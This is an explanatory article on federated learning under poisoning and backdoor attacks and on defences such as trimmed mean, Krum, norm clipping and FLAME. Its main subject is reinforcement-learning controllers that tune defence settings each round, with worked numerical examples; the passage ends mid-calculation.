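# Learned tuning of defence settings in federated learning under attack

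## Federated training, the attacks on it and the settings a server must choose

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its many separate owners. Each owner, called a *client* (for instance a phone or a hospital), computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change, its *update*, to a central server. The server combines the updates into an improved model and sends it back to the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google, with phones in mind. The text people type and the photos they take are useful for training a keyboard or photo app, but much of this data is too private to collect.

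This kind of privacy weakens security. The server cannot see the data behind an update or how it was computed, so a malicious client can send anything. Researchers have proposed many defences, most of which have a number that someone must choose, such as how many extreme values to discard, how far to shrink large updates, or how much of the finished model to remove. Usually an engineer fixes this number before training or writes a schedule that changes it according to a formula. Learned tuning instead uses a *controller*, a policy trained with reinforcement learning or a game model, to pick new values in every round, against attackers who may also be learning.

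### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model whose parameters, a long list of numbers, make up the vector $w^t$. It picks a random subset of the clients and sends them this model. Each of those clients runs one or more steps of gradient descent on its own data, that is, it makes small corrections that reduce the model's error there, and returns its update $g_i^t$. The server then applies its *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns many updates into one, and changes the model accordingly:

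$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta \cdot \mathrm{Aggr}(\{g_i^t\})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because updates in this notation point towards higher error. The server sends the new model to a fresh sample of clients, and the cycle repeats. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trains a controller for such a server, simulates 100 clients and samples a tenth of them each round. It runs 500 rounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

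The original aggregation rule is a plain weighted average. In the FedAvg algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, client $k$'s contribution has weight $n_k/n$, where $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total across clients. Clients also take more than one local training step before they report, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step. This reduction matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

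### Data that differ between clients

Each client's data depend on its owner. One person may photograph dogs and another receipts, so neither collection resembles the clients' combined data. McMahan and colleagues call such data *non-IID*, meaning that the examples on different clients are not independent draws from one common distribution, and they treat this as a defining feature of the federated setting.

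Experimenters need a way to control how much the clients' data differ. Li and colleagues divide the clients into as many groups as the dataset has classes, here ten, and send each training image of class $c$ to group $c$ with probability $q$ and to each of the other groups with probability $(1-q)/9$. At $q = 0.1$ every group receives the same mixture. At their standard value of $q = 0.5$, about half of a client's images belong to a single class, and at $q = 1$ all of them do.

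Honest clients with different data send different updates, which makes attacks hard to detect because an update's distance from the others is often the only sign of malice available to the server. If only one client has pictures of a rare object, its update may be as far from the others as an attacker's, yet it may also be the update that would improve the model most.

Much of the early theory put this difficulty aside. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every machine draws its data from the same distribution, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the honest updates themselves all come from one distribution. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, whether from malice or a hardware fault.) The guarantees below therefore assume easier conditions than those in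 which phones train keyboard models.

### What the attackers aim at

*Untargeted poisoning* aims to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. A *backdoor attack* makes the model give a label of the attacker's choosing when an input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, but behave normally on other inputs. *Backdoor accuracy* is the share of triggered inputs that receive that label, so a defender wants it low.

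Untargeted and backdoor attacks affect accuracy very differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Li and colleagues, a server that used plain averaging reached an average accuracy of 0.71 without an attack and 0.14 under an untargeted attack. Under a backdoor attack, its accuracy stayed at 0.71, but backdoor accuracy rose from 0.10, about chance level for ten classes, to 1.0. An operator who monitored only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor attack.

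Four attack methods come up again and again in this literature under their abbreviations. The aims of the untargeted pair are as Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, describe them:

- IPM (inner product manipulation) aims to turn the combined update against the direction that would reduce the error, so that training stops making progress.
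- LMP (local model poisoning) aims to push the combined update as far as it can in a harmful direction while the malicious updates still get past a robust aggregation rule.
- BFL (backdoor federated learning) aims to plant a trigger through clients that train on doctored samples.
- DBA (distributed backdoor attack) aims at the same result with the trigger split into pieces, each held by a different client.

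Li and colleagues define a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker inserts a trigger into a sample and changes the sample's label to the target. Liang and colleagues write that the labels stay unchanged, which is true of a "clean label" variant but not of the attack Li and colleagues define.

Li and colleagues class all four methods as non-adaptive, because the attacker follows a set strategy whatever the server does. They also test attackers that learn how to act against the defence, and mixed attacks in which some clients carry out untargeted poisoning while others plant a backdoor.

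### Defences that act during training

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single malicious client can make any fixed weighted sum of the updates, including a plain average, equal any vector it chooses, provided its own weight is not zero. A robust aggregation rule must therefore base each update's influence on the values of the updates.

Suppose that ten clients send the following values for one coordinate, that is, for one of the model's many parameters:

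0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, −9, −9

Eight of the ten clients are honest, and the mean of the values they send is 1.0. The mean across all ten is −1.0, so the server would move this parameter by the same amount as the honest mean but in the opposite direction.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. With ten values, that is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth in order, here 0.95. The median is appealing partly because it has no setting to choose, but it discards most of the information in the updates.

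The *trimmed mean* discards a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the form that Yin and colleagues give, with $m$ clients and $U_k$ the set of values that remain for coordinate $k$ after trimming, the result is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The share $\beta$ is the *trim rate*. At a trim rate of 0.1, the server drops one value at each end, a −9 and the 1.2. The other attacker's −9 remains, so the mean of the eight values left is −0.275. At 0.2, the server drops both −9s, the 1.2 and a 1.1, and the mean is 0.95. This is slightly below the honest values' mean of 1.0 because the rule trims both ends even when all the attackers are at one end, so it also removes the two highest honest values.

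If the attackers had sent −9,000 instead of −9, trimming one value at each end would have given about −1,124, while trimming two would still have given 0.95. More generally, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients can fail by an arbitrary amount when there are more than $\hat f$ of them.

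Why not trim heavily and be safe? Chen and colleagues answer this as well. They measure a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$: the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. For $n$ clients of which $f$ are malicious, no rule built for $\hat f \ge f$ can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

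With ten clients and two attackers, this floor is 0.33 for a rule built to withstand two attackers, 0.6 for one built to withstand three, and 1.0 for one built to withstand four. These are worst cases and may not occur. In the example above, trimming three or four values at each end also gives 0.95, because the honest values are close together and it hardly matters which of them are kept.

The choice of trim rate matters a good deal when the data are non-i.i.d. Suppose the eight honest values stay the same, but the two attackers are replaced by two honest clients that hold unusual data and each send 5. The server should now find a mean of 1.8. The trim rate of 0.2 that protected the model from the attackers instead removes both unusual clients, a fifth of the honest population, and returns 1.05.

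The right trim rate also changes from round to round, because the server samples its clients at random. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, ten of the 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten clients per round. With these numbers, about a third of rounds can be expected to contain no malicious client, and about 6% to contain three or more. A trim rate set for the average number of malicious clients will therefore be wrong in most rounds.

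Even a well-chosen rule leaves some damage behind. Yin and colleagues show that for strongly convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class that does not include neural networks, no method can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $m$ the number of machines and, in this formula, $n$ the number of examples on each. The trimmed mean reaches that order. The first term does not contain $m$, so recruiting more clients does nothing to remove it as long as the malicious share stays the same.

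*Krum* compares whole updates instead of single coordinates. For each update it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, where $f$ is the server's estimate of the number of malicious clients, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues count only near neighbours because, if every distance counted, a few malicious updates placed very far away could shift the mean of all updates towards another malicious update, which would then be selected. Their proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, so ten clients allow for at most three attackers. If the ten numbers above were complete updates and $f$ were 2, each would be scored against its six nearest neighbours. A value of 1.0 scores 0.08 and a value of −9 scores about 492, so Krum returns 1.0.

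That is a good result here, but Krum discards nine updates to get it. It also relies heavily on honest updates resembling one another. *Cronus* (2019) describes the intuition behind the rule as a normal distribution of updates in which the benign ones are close together. Non-i.i.d. data break this assumption. A variant, MultiKrum, keeps several well-scoring updates instead of one. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners often prefer MultiKrum because it gives better results, although it had no proof of robustness before that paper.

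In *FLTrust*, the server holds a small sample of data, the *root data*, and uses it to compute its own update in each round. The server gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own, gives none to those that point the opposite way, and rescales them all to the length of its own update. Li and colleagues give the server only 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues object that even a sample this small is not always possible, because one good enough to represent the clients' data may raise the privacy concern that federated learning was supposed to avoid.

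*Norm clipping* limits how much any one client can do in a round. The server chooses a *clipping norm* $c$, the greatest length an update may have, and scales longer updates down to it:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

A clipping norm of 1 scales an update of length 5 by 0.2, so the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and keeps its direction. Updates shorter than the clipping norm do not change.

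Clipping limits an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker. If the ten numbers in the example were again complete updates, a clipping norm of 1 would turn each −9 into −1 and slightly reduce the larger honest values. The plain average would rise from −1.0 to 0.56, which is in the right direction but about half the right size. A clipping norm of 0.2 would reduce each attacker's update to −0.2 and every honest update to 0.2. The average would then be only 0.12, so the model would learn very slowly. Combining two defences does not always improve on using one. Clipping at 1 and then trimming two values at each end gives 0.93, marginally worse than trimming alone.

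### Defences that act on the finished model

The rules described so far target updates that are outliers or have too large a norm. A patient backdoor attacker can avoid sending either kind, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues neither the trimmed mean nor FLTrust kept backdoors out. Another group of defences therefore works on the model after training.

*Neuron clipping*, in the version named NeuroClip, caps the activations of the model's neurons, which are the intermediate values the network computes. The idea is that a trigger works by driving some of these values unusually high. The cap is called the *neuron clip range*. If it is too high, the trigger still works, and if it is too low, the model loses activations it needs for ordinary inputs. *Pruning* removes suspect neurons, and the *pruning rate* sets the share removed. The trade-off is similar, since neurons that serve a backdoor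 may also be needed for ordinary inputs.

Li and colleagues write this stage as a function $h$ applied to the trained model, $\hat w = h(w)$. The server hands out the repaired copy $\hat w$ when training ends, or earlier to a client that leaves, but never feeds it back into training. A badly chosen pruning rate therefore damages only the copy, and the server can try another value on the original. The trim rate and the clipping norm, however, shape the model from which the next round starts, so a poor choice in round 40 still has some effect on the model in round 400.

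### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for learning, by trial and error, to make decisions whose consequences arrive over time. At each step the learner observes a *state*, which describes the situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that says how well things are going. The rule that leads from states to actions is the *policy*. It is often a neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of a single choice. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward over a whole run of steps. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, write that total for a run of $H$ steps as

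$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h} R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps further on carries about 37% of the weight of one now. For a server under attack, one step is one round of federated training and the action is a choice of defence settings. A very small clipping norm may give the safest model this round and a badly undertrained one a hundred rounds later, and a policy trained on the discounted total has a reason to take both into account.

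## Fixed settings and hand-designed schedules

The obvious way to choose a defence setting is to try several values and keep the best. Li and colleagues did this for norm clipping and neuron clipping on a ten-class image task to get strong baselines for their controller. The table gives their results under DBA, the split-trigger backdoor attack, and under a mixed attack in which some clients use the untargeted attack IPM and others plant a backdoor with BFL.

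| Defence | Setting | DBA: accuracy | DBA: backdoor accuracy | IPM + BFL: accuracy | IPM + BFL: backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping norm | 0.2 | 0.6313 | 0.9987 | 0.6060 | 0.5123 |
| Clipping norm | 0.1 | 0.5192 | 0.6994 | 0.4917 | 0.2104 |
| Clipping norm | 0.05 | 0.3610 | 0.4392 | 0.3614 | 0.2253 |
| Neuron clip range | 10 | 0.6221 | 0.9974 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |
| Neuron clip range | 6 | 0.6141 | 0.9984 | 0.1 | 0 |
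| Neuron clip range | 1 | 0.2515 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under DBA, each reduction in the clipping norm weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy. At a norm of 0.2, the model classified 63% of ordinary images correctly but gave the attacker's label to almost every triggered one. At 0.05, the trigger still worked 44% of the time, and accuracy had dropped to 36%. The effect of neuron clipping changed more abruptly. Lowering the range from 10 to 6 made almost no difference, while lowering it to 1 removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to about a quarter. A better value may lie between 6 and 1, but the published results don't include one.

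Li and colleagues ranked settings by accuracy minus backdoor accuracy. By that score, the best of the three clipping norms is 0.05 under DBA but 0.1 under the mixed attack. Under the mixed attack, lowering the norm from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 13 points without reducing backdoor accuracy. The score is debatable because it ranks a model that guesses at random but has no backdoor (score 0.1) above a model with 63% accuracy and a working backdoor (score −0.37). An operator who gave accuracy double weight would choose a norm of 0.1 under DBA instead of 0.05.

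No neuron clip range helped against the mixed attack. Accuracy stayed at 0.1, the chance level, because neuron clipping only repairs the finished model and IPM had already ruined training.

An operator could not tune this way outside a simulation, because measuring backdoor accuracy requires the trigger and the target label. Li and colleagues knew both because they had planted the backdoor themselves. Their search covered seven clipping norms from 0.01 to 1 and five neuron clip ranges from 2 to 10. Trying every pair would take seven full training runs per attack, one for each clipping norm, because the server can test all five neuron clip ranges on the same finished model. Real attackers might also behave differently in every run.

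### Why the best value changes

If the server clips updates at $c$ and then averages them, a malicious share $\alpha$ of the clients can shift the average by at most $\alpha c$. When that share doubles, the server has to halve $c$ to keep the same limit, which also reduces what honest clients contribute.

How well a fixed clipping norm works also depends on how much of their training data the attackers poison. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tested fixed norms on a model that detects intrusions in the network traffic of household devices. With a clipping norm of 10, backdoor accuracy reached 100% once the attackers had poisoned at least 35% of their data. With a norm of 0.5, backdoor accuracy was 0%, but ordinary accuracy was also 0%.

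Honest updates also become shorter as training goes on, as Nguyen and colleagues found on all three datasets they measured. A fixed clipping norm that shortens many updates in round 10 may therefore exceed the length of every honest update by round 400. Clipping would then affect only attackers, who could still send updates much longer than anyone else's.

The right scale is hard to guess even without attackers. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) measured the lengths of updates on six tasks. Without the shortest and longest tenth in each round, the lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the tasks, and from 0.25 to 3.6 over the course of one task.

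Settings also affect each other, so a value chosen for one defence alone can be wrong once others are added. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the least random noise that would remove every backdoor from the traffic model when 40 of 100 clients were malicious. With noise as the only defence, they needed a standard deviation of 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54%. When the server also filtered and clipped the updates, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough and accuracy was 100%.

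### Clipping at the typical update length

A hand-designed schedule replaces the fixed number with a formula. Andrew and colleagues' formula keeps the clipping norm close to a chosen quantile of the update lengths, such as the median.

They designed it for privacy and not for defence. In *differential privacy*, the server adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular person's data went into it. The noise has to be proportional to the clipping norm. If the clipping norm is too high, the noise swamps the model, and if it is too low, the updates lose information. The update formula is

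$$C^{t+1} = C^t \cdot \exp\left(-\eta_C\,(\bar b^t - \gamma)\right)$$

where $C^t$ is the clipping norm in round $t$, $\bar b^t$ is the share of sampled clients whose updates are no longer than $C^t$, $\gamma$ is the target quantile and $\eta_C$ sets the speed of adjustment. If more than a share $\gamma$ of the updates fit within the clipping norm, it falls, and if fewer do, it rises. It settles where exactly that share fits, which is what the quantile means.

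Andrew and colleagues used $\eta_C = 0.2$. With a clipping norm of 1.0, the median as the target ($\gamma = 0.5$) and eight of ten updates shorter than 1.0, the new clipping norm is $\exp(-0.2 \times 0.3)$, or about 0.94. If all ten updates were longer than the clipping norm in every round, the norm would rise by about 10.5% per round and grow tenfold in about 23 rounds. A starting value that is far too low therefore does little harm, and Andrew and colleagues started every task at 0.1.

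They compared the median with the best of five fixed clipping norms, which they picked for each task after seeing the results. The median did as well or marginally better on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, which uses data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed norm scored 56.1, because this task needed unusually heavy clipping. But a fixed norm was better there only if the engineer chose almost exactly the right value. On the validation data, the best norm, 16, scored 55.1, while the next one they tried, 27.3, scored only 51.8.

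None of the clients in these experiments were malicious. In the original design, each client clips its own update and reports in one bit whether the update was short enough, so an attacker could lie about the bit or skip the clipping. A server that sees the updates can clip them and compute the bits itself, but attackers can still push the quantile up by sending very long updates. If 20% of the clients do this, the clipping norm settles at a length that half of all updates, or 62.5% of the honest ones, fit within. That is somewhat too high, but the attackers cannot push it any further.

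Newer privacy research uses similar rules. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) sets the clipping norm from statistics of the update lengths. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) adapts the norm by round and by network layer. On a regression task, this mechanism reached its target score with a privacy budget of about 0.1, while a static version needed 0.4 (a lower budget means stronger privacy).

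Nguyen and colleagues use the median against backdoors. In each round of their method, FLAME, the server takes four steps:

1. It compares the directions of the updates and keeps only the largest group of similar ones, which must contain more than half of the clients.
2. It computes the median length $S_t$ of all the updates, including those it has just rejected.
3. It clips the remaining updates to $S_t$ and averages them.
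4. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to the new model.

In the earlier example, eight of the ten updates are honest, with values between 0.8 and 1.2, and two attackers send −9. The median length is 1.05. The filter removes both attackers' updates because they point the opposite way, and clipping shortens three honest updates slightly. The average is 0.97, close to the honest mean of 1.0. If the filter had not removed the attackers' updates, clipping would have reduced each to −1.05 and the average would have been 0.57. Both results would be the same if the attackers had sent −9,000, because the median length would still be 1.05.

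On the household traffic data, where clipping norms of 0.5 and 10 had failed in opposite ways, the median kept backdoor accuracy at 0% while ordinary accuracy stayed high. This is good evidence for the schedule because the experiment compares fixed and moving clipping norms directly. In a broader comparison on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues also report that a simple combination of clustering, a fixed clipping norm of 1.0 and fixed noise left backdoor accuracy at 51.9% and ordinary accuracy at 60%, against 0% and 90% for FLAME. But the two methods cluster updates differently, so the moving settings may account for only part of the gap.

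FLAME depends on an honest majority. In tests that varied the share of malicious clients, it stopped working once they made up half. Below that level, an attacker can avoid clipping by keeping each update shorter than the median, so that only the filter and the noise can counter the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried an attack of this general kind, in which 80 of 200 clients doctored varying shares of their data to make their updates resemble the honest ones. Backdoor accuracy was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with all of FLAME's steps.

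### Rules with a proof

A schedule can work well in tests and still fail against an attack that nobody tried, so a proof is valuable. *Adaptive robust clipping*, or ARC, from *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), has one. The server applies it before an ordinary robust aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean. For $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it computes

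$$k = \left\lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f) \right\rfloor$$

and shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With ten clients and two attackers, $2 \times 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$, so $k = 3$. The lengths in the example, from the top, are 9, 9, 1.2 and 1.1. The two attackers' updates therefore become −1.1 and the honest 1.2 becomes 1.1.

This works because $k \ge f$ whenever at most half of the clients are malicious. The $k+1$ longest updates must then include at least one honest update, so the clipping norm cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update, whatever the attackers send.

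The paper proves that ARC preserves the guarantee of the aggregation rule that follows it. Earlier work had established a lower bound on the error of any robust method when clients have different data. The paper also proves that ARC can get below this bound if the honest updates have bounded length at the start of training. With an arbitrary starting model, ARC does not improve the worst case.

The formula still requires a value for $f$. If the server assumes one attacker and there are two, $k$ is 1, and the server clips the longest update to the length of the second longest. Both updates come from attackers and have length 9, so nothing changes. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the average number of attackers per round is one, but about a quarter of rounds contain two or more. Assuming three attackers would cover about 99% of rounds, but the server would then clip four of the ten updates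 in every round, even in the one-third of rounds that contain no attacker.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, clip the shared model instead of the updates. After aggregation, the server scales the model's whole parameter vector down to a maximum length $\rho_t$ and adds random noise:

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{w_t}{\max(1, \lVert w_t \rVert / \rho_t)} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma_t^2 I)$$

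The scaling is the same as in norm clipping. The bound $\rho_t$ can differ between rounds, but the algorithm takes it as given and does not compute it from the updates.

After training, the CRFL server makes many noisy copies of the final model and predicts each input's label by a vote among them. If one label has a large enough lead, CRFL certifies that a backdoor below a certain size could not have changed the answer. Otherwise, it abstains. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.1%, the statistical margin on each vote share is about 6 percentage points, so the winning label needs a lead of about 12 points.

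Few defences against backdoors offer a certificate of this kind, but its threat model is narrow. Xie and colleagues assume that all the attackers act in the same round and train honestly in every other round. The proof does not cover an attacker who sends small poisoned updates over hundreds of rounds, or who changes tactics in response to the defence.

FLAME also has a theorem that a model with enough differential privacy is free of backdoors, because it would behave almost identically with and without the poisoned data. Nguyen and colleagues prove their results only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. A bigger problem is that their privacy guarantee is very weak. Differential privacy ensures that changing the data makes no outcome more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 395 in one application and to 3,705 and 4,191 in the others.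 Even $e^{395}$ has 172 digits, so the limit rules out practically nothing and the case for FLAME rests on its experiments.

### Attackers who do not attack in every round

The number of poisoned updates can change from round to round even when the number of malicious clients does not. Suppose four of the sampled clients are malicious and each independently attacks with probability 1/2 in every round. The most likely number of poisoned updates is two, but this occurs in only six out of sixteen rounds on average.

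*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who decide independently in each round whether to poison or to behave well and gain trust. Its server relies on a few clients known to be honest (at least two) instead of estimating the number of attackers.

The server first projects all updates onto the two directions in which they differ most, so that each update becomes a point on a plane. It then groups points that lie close together. The critical setting is the radius that counts as close, which the server recalculates each round from the distances between known honest clients. Zhang and colleagues say a fixed radius would not work because the size and direction of updates change during training.

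Updates from honest clients with unusual data may be too far from the main group to join it. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server repeats the grouping with these points included, so an isolated honest update can connect to the group through them. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

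Zhang and colleagues report better results than other defences with both small and large shares of attackers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news dataset called MIND. They assume that the attackers do not know the aggregation rule, which is a strong assumption for a published method. An attacker who knew the rule could send a few decoy updates that differ wildly in two directions, so that the projection would pick up those directions and miss the real attack in a third. Nguyen and colleagues consider such decoys in their analysis. The known honest clients are another weak point, because two with nearly identical data would give a radius that excludes most other clients.

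*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) learns what honest updates look like and keeps using that profile. During the first rounds, the server groups updates by direction and records the mean and variance of similarity within the largest group. Later it accepts only updates that fit this distribution. Sameera and colleagues report that GShield improved accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65% against attackers who relabel training examples of one class as another.

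An attacker who joins late and poisons only occasionally gains little against GShield, because the server judges updates against a profile that does not depend on recent behaviour. However, the method assumes that no attackers are present in the early rounds. Anyone who takes part from the start can influence the profile used to judge all later updates.

### Are these rules short-sighted?

Li and colleagues describe as *myopic* the existing dynamic defences that adjust the learning rate, the clipping norm or a regularisation term during training. These defences set each value to suit the current round, whereas a controller trained on total reward also accounts for the effect on later rounds. One example Li and colleagues give is a dynamic clipping method that Guo and co-authors published in 2021 to defend against distributed backdoors.

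The description fits the rules above. Some of them use information from earlier rounds, since the formula of Andrew and colleagues starts from the previous clipping norm and GShield keeps its profile, but none of them accounts for future rounds.

An attacker can sometimes exploit this. Suppose a server uses the formula of Andrew and colleagues with a target quantile of 0.9, one of the five values they tested, and 20% of the clients always send extremely long updates. At most 80% of updates can then fit within the clipping norm, however high it is, so the formula keeps raising it. Once the norm has passed the longest honest update, it grows by 2% per round. After a hundred such rounds it is more than seven times as high, and the attackers can do seven times as much damage in a single round.

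A controller trained against this attack might learn to prevent it, but an engineer could also prevent it by choosing the median as the target. The same attackers could then raise the clipping norm no further than the 62.5% point of the honest updates, as calculated above. The rule ignores future effects with either target, so only the choice of quantile makes it exploitable.

Neuron clipping and pruning change only a copy of the model, so the settings chosen for them in one round have no effect on the next. Planning ahead can improve the choice of clipping norm and trim rate, but for the neuron clip range and pruning rate it has no advantage over a rule based only on the current round.

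A proof can also make planning less important. ARC's limit on the clipping norm holds in every round, whatever updates up to $f$ attackers send, so it applies equally to an attacker who plans many rounds ahead and one who acts at random. Li and colleagues have no comparable result for the shared model. Their convergence theorem covers the controller's training and does not bound the damage an attacker can do.

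But guarantees of this type still allow attackers considerable influence. Chen, Zhang and Huang's bound implies that even the best rule for ten clients and two attackers can miss the honest mean by 0.58 times the typical spread of honest updates. That spread is large when clients hold very different data. The bound also limits only the size of the error, and a backdoor may need only a small error in the right direction. A planner might limit attacks that these guarantees still allow, particularly those of a patient backdoor attacker.

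Li and colleagues compare their controllers only with defences that use fixed settings. One of these is CRFL, which has a single norm bound and a single noise level. On MNIST under DBA, its backdoor accuracy was 0.215, about the same as the 0.226 of their controller meta-SG. Under a backdoor attack that itself used reinforcement learning, CRFL's backdoor accuracy rose to 0.90 while meta-SG's stayed at 0.21. The fixed setting clearly did worse against this attack, although Li and colleagues do not report how much either defence reduced ordinary accuracy. The result does not show whether meta-SG did better because it planned ahead or simply because it could change its settings, since they did not test a median-based clipping norm, which can also change.

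## How a learned controller sets the parameters each round

Before a controller can learn to plan, its designers must define what it observes, what it can change and what counts as success. Li and colleagues do this with a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict the next state.

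### State, action and reward

For a server under attack, the process has four parts:

- The state is the shared model at the start of the round, $s^t = w^t$.
- The action is a set of three numbers, $a^t = (c^t, \beta^t, \varepsilon^t)$: the clipping norm, the trim rate and the neuron clip range. If the server prunes neurons instead of clipping them, the third number is the pruning rate.
- The transition to the next state is an ordinary round of federated training, in which the server aggregates the updates with the chosen clipping norm and trim rate.
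- The reward is $r^t = -F(\hat w^t)$, where $F$ is the average loss on the clients' data and $\hat w^t$ is the copy of the model that the server has repaired by neuron clipping or pruning.

A non-adaptive attacker's updates are part of the environment, like the random choice of clients, so each attack creates a different decision process with its own best policy. If the attacker learns, the problem becomes a game between the attacker and the controller.

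The action could in principle be the entire next model. Li and colleagues restrict it to three numbers, and the state to the model's last two hidden layers, because the search would otherwise take too much time and memory.

The controller's state contains the model but not the clients' updates, whereas a median-based clipping norm depends only on the updates. The controller can learn that honest updates become shorter as the model improves. However, the server draws each round's ten clients at random, so the controller cannot infer from the model how many of them are malicious. Its trim rate is therefore a compromise between rounds with few attackers and rounds with many, as a fixed trim rate would be.

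Li and colleagues let the clipping norm take any value up to the length of the longest update in the round, so the updates do affect it in one way. They do not specify how they convert the policy's output to a value in this range, which changes each round. If the output were a fraction of the maximum, an attacker could loosen the defence with a single very long update. For example, an output of 0.1 would give a clipping norm of 0.9 when the longest update has length 9, and 900 when it has length 9,000. A fixed upper limit on the range would prevent this.

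### One round, step by step

With the ten updates from the earlier example, two of them attackers' updates of −9, a round might go as follows:

1. The server feeds the state into the policy network, which returns a clipping norm of 1, a trim rate of 0.2 and a neuron clip range of 7.
2. The server clips the updates to a length of 1.
3. It drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the other six, which gives 0.93.
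4. It changes the shared model. With a learning rate of 0.05, this parameter falls by about 0.047.
5. It copies the new model, caps the copy's neuron activations at 7 and measures the copy's loss. If the loss is 0.9, the reward is −0.9.
6. It stores the old state, the three numbers, the reward and the new state as one *experience*, from which the learning algorithm can draw later.

The next round starts from the model without the cap. The server cannot access the clients' data, so during live training it estimates the loss mainly from artificial images.

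The loss here is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3, and a perfect model has a loss of 0. Most rewards therefore lie between −2.3 and 0, although a confidently wrong model can get a lower one.

The formal definition differs slightly from these steps because it computes the reward from $w^t$, the model at the start of the round. The clipping norm and trim rate of round $t$ first affect $w^{t+1}$, so they would not affect the reward until one round later. Taken literally, the definition would give a controller that maximised only the immediate reward no guidance on these two of its three settings. The delay hardly matters for a controller that maximises long-term reward, since one extra round of discounting reduces later rewards by only 1%.

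### Scoring a repair before it is needed

Li and colleagues score the repaired copy in every round, even if nobody receives it, because a client can leave at any point and needs a good model when it does. A reward based only on the final round would not reflect how good the model was for a client that left in round 150.

Frequent scores also make learning easier. A run of 500 rounds involves 1,500 choices, and a single reward at the end would make it hard to tell which ones mattered. A discount factor of 0.99 would also reduce that reward to less than 1% of its value when it is credited to choices in the first round.

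Scoring the repaired copy instead of the original affects how the controller uses the other two settings. If neuron clipping can remove a backdoor from the copy without much loss of accuracy, also preventing the backdoor during training does not improve the score, so the controller can choose a looser clipping norm and let the model learn faster.

This is sensible if only the repaired copy is ever deployed. However, clients receive the original model every round during training. If a phone already used that model to suggest words, the repair would not protect it, and the reward includes no penalty for this.

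### Accepting a loss now for a gain later

With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards still count enough to justify a higher loss early on. For example, a tighter clipping norm might slow learning and raise the loss by 0.1 in each of the first 50 rounds, but also block more of the attack and so lower the loss by 0.1 in each of the remaining 450.

The discounted cost is

$$0.1 \times \sum_{t=0}^{49} 0.99^t \approx 3.95$$

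and the discounted gain is

$$0.1 \times \sum_{t=50}^{499} 0.99^t \approx 5.98$$

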